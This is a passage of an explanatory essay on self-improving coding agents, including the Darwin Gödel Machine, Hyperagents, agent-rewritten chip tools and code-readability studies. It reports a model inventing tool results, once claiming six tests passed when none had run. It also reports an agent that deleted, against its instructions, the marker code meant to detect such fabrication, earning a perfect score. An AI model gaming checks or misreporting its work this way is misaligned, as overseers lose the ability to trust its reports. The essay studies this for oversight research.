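3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

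One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model itself didn't change in either run, so the gains came from the code around it. The gains also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

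Keeping an archive of earlier versions helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the latest version performed worse than the one with the archive. A system in which the original agent made all the changes also performed worse.

The edits were ordinary. The original agent could only view or overwrite a whole file. A later one could view chosen lines and replace a single piece of text, but refused to make the replacement if that text appeared more than once. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The archive records each change as a list of removed and added lines, which a programmer could read in the usual way.

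Even the strongest agents were tested on only 200 SWE-bench tasks, though, which is probably too few to reveal a change that caused failures on one task in 1,000. A high score can also be misleading no matter how many tasks are used.

### A perfect score after two changes

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior. When the model worked from a very long text, it sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

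To detect invented tool results, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points. Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing invented results from the text. Agent 114, which was only two changes away from the original, scored 2. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The check then found no markers, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

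The harmful change is only about 20 lines long and easy to read. It replaces the markers with a tidier record of each tool's name, input and result, using a "structured format instead of text markers", according to a comment in the code. As with the bank's sorting routine, a reviewer could follow the code without seeing what was wrong with it. Someone who knew what the markers were for could have spotted the problem in a minute, but someone who didn't might well have approved the change.

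Hiding the checking code from the agents evidently didn't prevent this kind of cheating altogether, but the researchers report that it happened more often when they left the code visible.

### Agents that edit how they improve

Other groups have built similar systems. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns et al., 2025) went from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al.) found that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how much it can still improve, so its system also considers how the agent's descendants perform. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its program while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools mid-task. Reviewers have less chance to read these changes before they take effect than with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where every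 version is a separate program.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that produced instructions for the next improvement, which people had written. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. Their agents can edit both the code that does the tasks and the code that makes later edits. Their score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the earlier system's did. Their accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71% on new papers. Part of that gain came from learning the answer format, which the original agent got wrong.

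The best evidence that the agents had become better at making improvements comes from a task they hadn't practised, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers gave the original improvement code 50 attempts to produce a good grader, and in a typical run the best result scored zero. Improvement code that had evolved on the other tasks produced graders whose marks matched those of human experts 63% of the time.

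The published samples of what these agents wrote are easy to read. One agent added a Python class called PerformanceTracker, which records each version's score and calculates whether the recent average is rising. Another kept notes in English. In one note, it described version 55 as the most accurate judge of papers but "too harsh", and suggested combining version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's better balance. Zhang and colleagues logged and published every change, but they still warn that such systems might evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

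Yu and Ren (2026), in *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, tried a similar method on a much larger program. Their agents rewrote parts of ABC, a tool for simplifying the logic of computer chips. Their version of ABC has 1.2 million lines of C. Another survey, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), says that editing code counts as an agent evolving only if the change affects how the agent handles later tasks. By that standard, the work on ABC is a borderline case, because the agents mainly changed the tool, though the planning agent could also propose changes to the rules they all followed.

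After each change, the new version of ABC simplified a set of test circuits, and a checker tried to prove that each one was logically equivalent to the original. A single mismatch was enough to reject the change. The final version's circuits were about 8% better on a combined measure of size and speed. People were to step in only after more than ten failed attempts in a row.

The agents produced 87,749 lines of C, and the whole project cost about $2,400 in model time. One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 11 working weeks to read it all. But nobody has to read the code to trust a particular circuit, because the checker can compare that circuit with its original. The checker is part of ABC, so the agents must not change it. Yu and Ren allowed each agent to change only certain directories.

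They also report that the new code closely matched ABC's existing style, including its names, comments and indentation. This is their own judgement, and they didn't test whether other programmers could understand the code.

### Shavit's prediction

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks this readability is temporary. Today's models write code that looks familiar because they learned from code written by people. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), he compares these models to chess and Go programs, which at first imitated human play. After training on millions of games against themselves, the programs made moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that models trained to optimise code will drop human habits of clarity and structure and find shortcuts that "work well and read terribly".

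He thinks people will then treat programs as "algorithmic objects" that they can test but mostly can't understand. AI tools would establish that the programs were correct and safe, and people could always ask the AI that wrote the code to explain or change it. Relying on that AI's explanation would be a weak safeguard if it tended to miss its own mistakes or was concealing something.

Shavit gives an argument but no measurements. The comparison with chess is partly reasonable, since rewarding a program only for results does nothing to encourage clarity. But unlike a chess program, which doesn't have to maintain its old games, a coding agent must keep reading and changing its old code. Language models also struggle with hard-to-read code, according to work by Hu and colleagues cited in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026).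 So training that rewarded agents for maintaining software over many changes might favour some kind of order.

That order might not help people, though. In Doria and colleagues' experiment, the leading models understood decompiled code about as well as the original source, which suggests that they depend much less than people do on helpful names and comments.

Ye and colleagues compared human-written Python with code generated by five recent models on 2,735 programming tasks and found them about equally readable overall. The models' code had its own typical faults, such as needless complexity, redundant comments and calls to unfamiliar library functions. Prompts that described the desired style were associated with more readable code. But the study measured readability with a scoring model rather than human readers, and the human-written functions had at most 100 lines.

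Code that agents keep extending does worse. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models write programs and then add features to them in several stages. One thing they measured was "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They scored each function with this formula:

complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly the number of separate routes through a function, and a function's score is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total score that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the bank's program has one large function with 20 routes and 100 lines, and ten small ones with 5 routes and 16 lines each. The large function scores 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones score 5 × 4 = 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 50%. If an agent adds a new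 type of account by putting 5 more routes and 44 more lines into the large function, that function's score rises to 25 × 12 = 300, and erosion rises to 300/500, or 60%.

Erosion increased in 77% of the runs. The agents' programs were twice as eroded as 473 human-written projects, and their share of repetitive or wasteful lines was 2.3 times as high. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and more slowly. Agents asked for cleaner code wrote better code at first, but it got worse just as fast.

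| Model | Erosion | Share of repetitive or wasteful lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.5 | 49% | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 48% |

The later of these OpenAI models wrote tidier code than the earlier one, while the code from Anthropic's models got slightly worse. Both companies now have stronger models, so the figures are already somewhat dated. The agents created problems that programmers know well, such as packing too much into one function and repeating the same lines in several places. Shavit predicts something stranger, and neither study found signs of it. But the agents were writing ordinary software on request. A better test of Shavit's prediction would use a model trained for a long time only on how well its code runs.

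Developers could also train for clarity, as Kirchner and colleagues did with solutions to mathematics problems, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding a measure of readability to the Darwin Gödel Machine's score could reward readable code, but agent 114 shows how an agent might raise that score without making the code clearer.

Readable code doesn't help much if nobody reads it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short Java program themselves and another with a chatbot's help, then planted faults in both. On average, people worked 20% faster on the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the faults. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The programs were small and the chatbot was fairly weak, so the experiment is weak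 evidence about large systems. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of whether people can follow the code or change history of an agent that has rewritten itself many times.

### Writing the code for the next model

AI companies run a slower and much larger version of the same loop, in which a model writes code that helps build its successor. According to an Anthropic report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

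These figures depend on what people count. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive said that models were writing 90% of the code on many of its teams. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company's average was closer to 50%. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, which is higher than some readers would infer from the official figure for May.

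Anthropic's engineers still choose the work, review the changes and decide which ones to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). But they now produce about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, The Decoder reports. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, reviewing with the same care would take eight hours now. So engineers must be spending far more time on review, reading much faster, or leaving more of it to AI.

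In a passage quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, the company says Claude's code was somewhat worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of its report. Even if that is right, eight times as much code of the same quality would contain about eight times as many faults.

Anthropic says that no AI can yet design its successor entirely by itself. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude was significantly helping to build the next version, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026).

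### Changes that leave no text

An agent consists of code, settings and instructions, and the learned numbers of its model. A change to each of these leaves a different kind of record:

| What changes | Example | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An agent gives itself a better editing tool | The lines it removed and added |
| Instructions and notes | An agent writes down which versions did well | Plain language, which may be wrong |
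| Learned numbers | A company trains a new model | The training code and data, but no explanation of what the new numbers do |

The self-rewriting agents described above worked mainly on the first two. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could also rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive. AI companies do train new models, and their AI-written code can affect that training.

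Suppose the bank uses a neural network to approve withdrawals, and an agent changes one line of the training program so that a wrong refusal counts twice as much as before. A reviewer can read that line and guess that the new network will refuse fewer customers. But training may alter billions of numbers in the network by small amounts, and the reviewer couldn't tell from reading them which customers the network now treats differently.

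The bank can keep the old numbers and restore them if something goes wrong. It can also give both networks the same 10,000 test withdrawals and list every case where their decisions differ. That list would be short enough to read, but wouldn't include any kind of withdrawal the bank hadn't thought to test.
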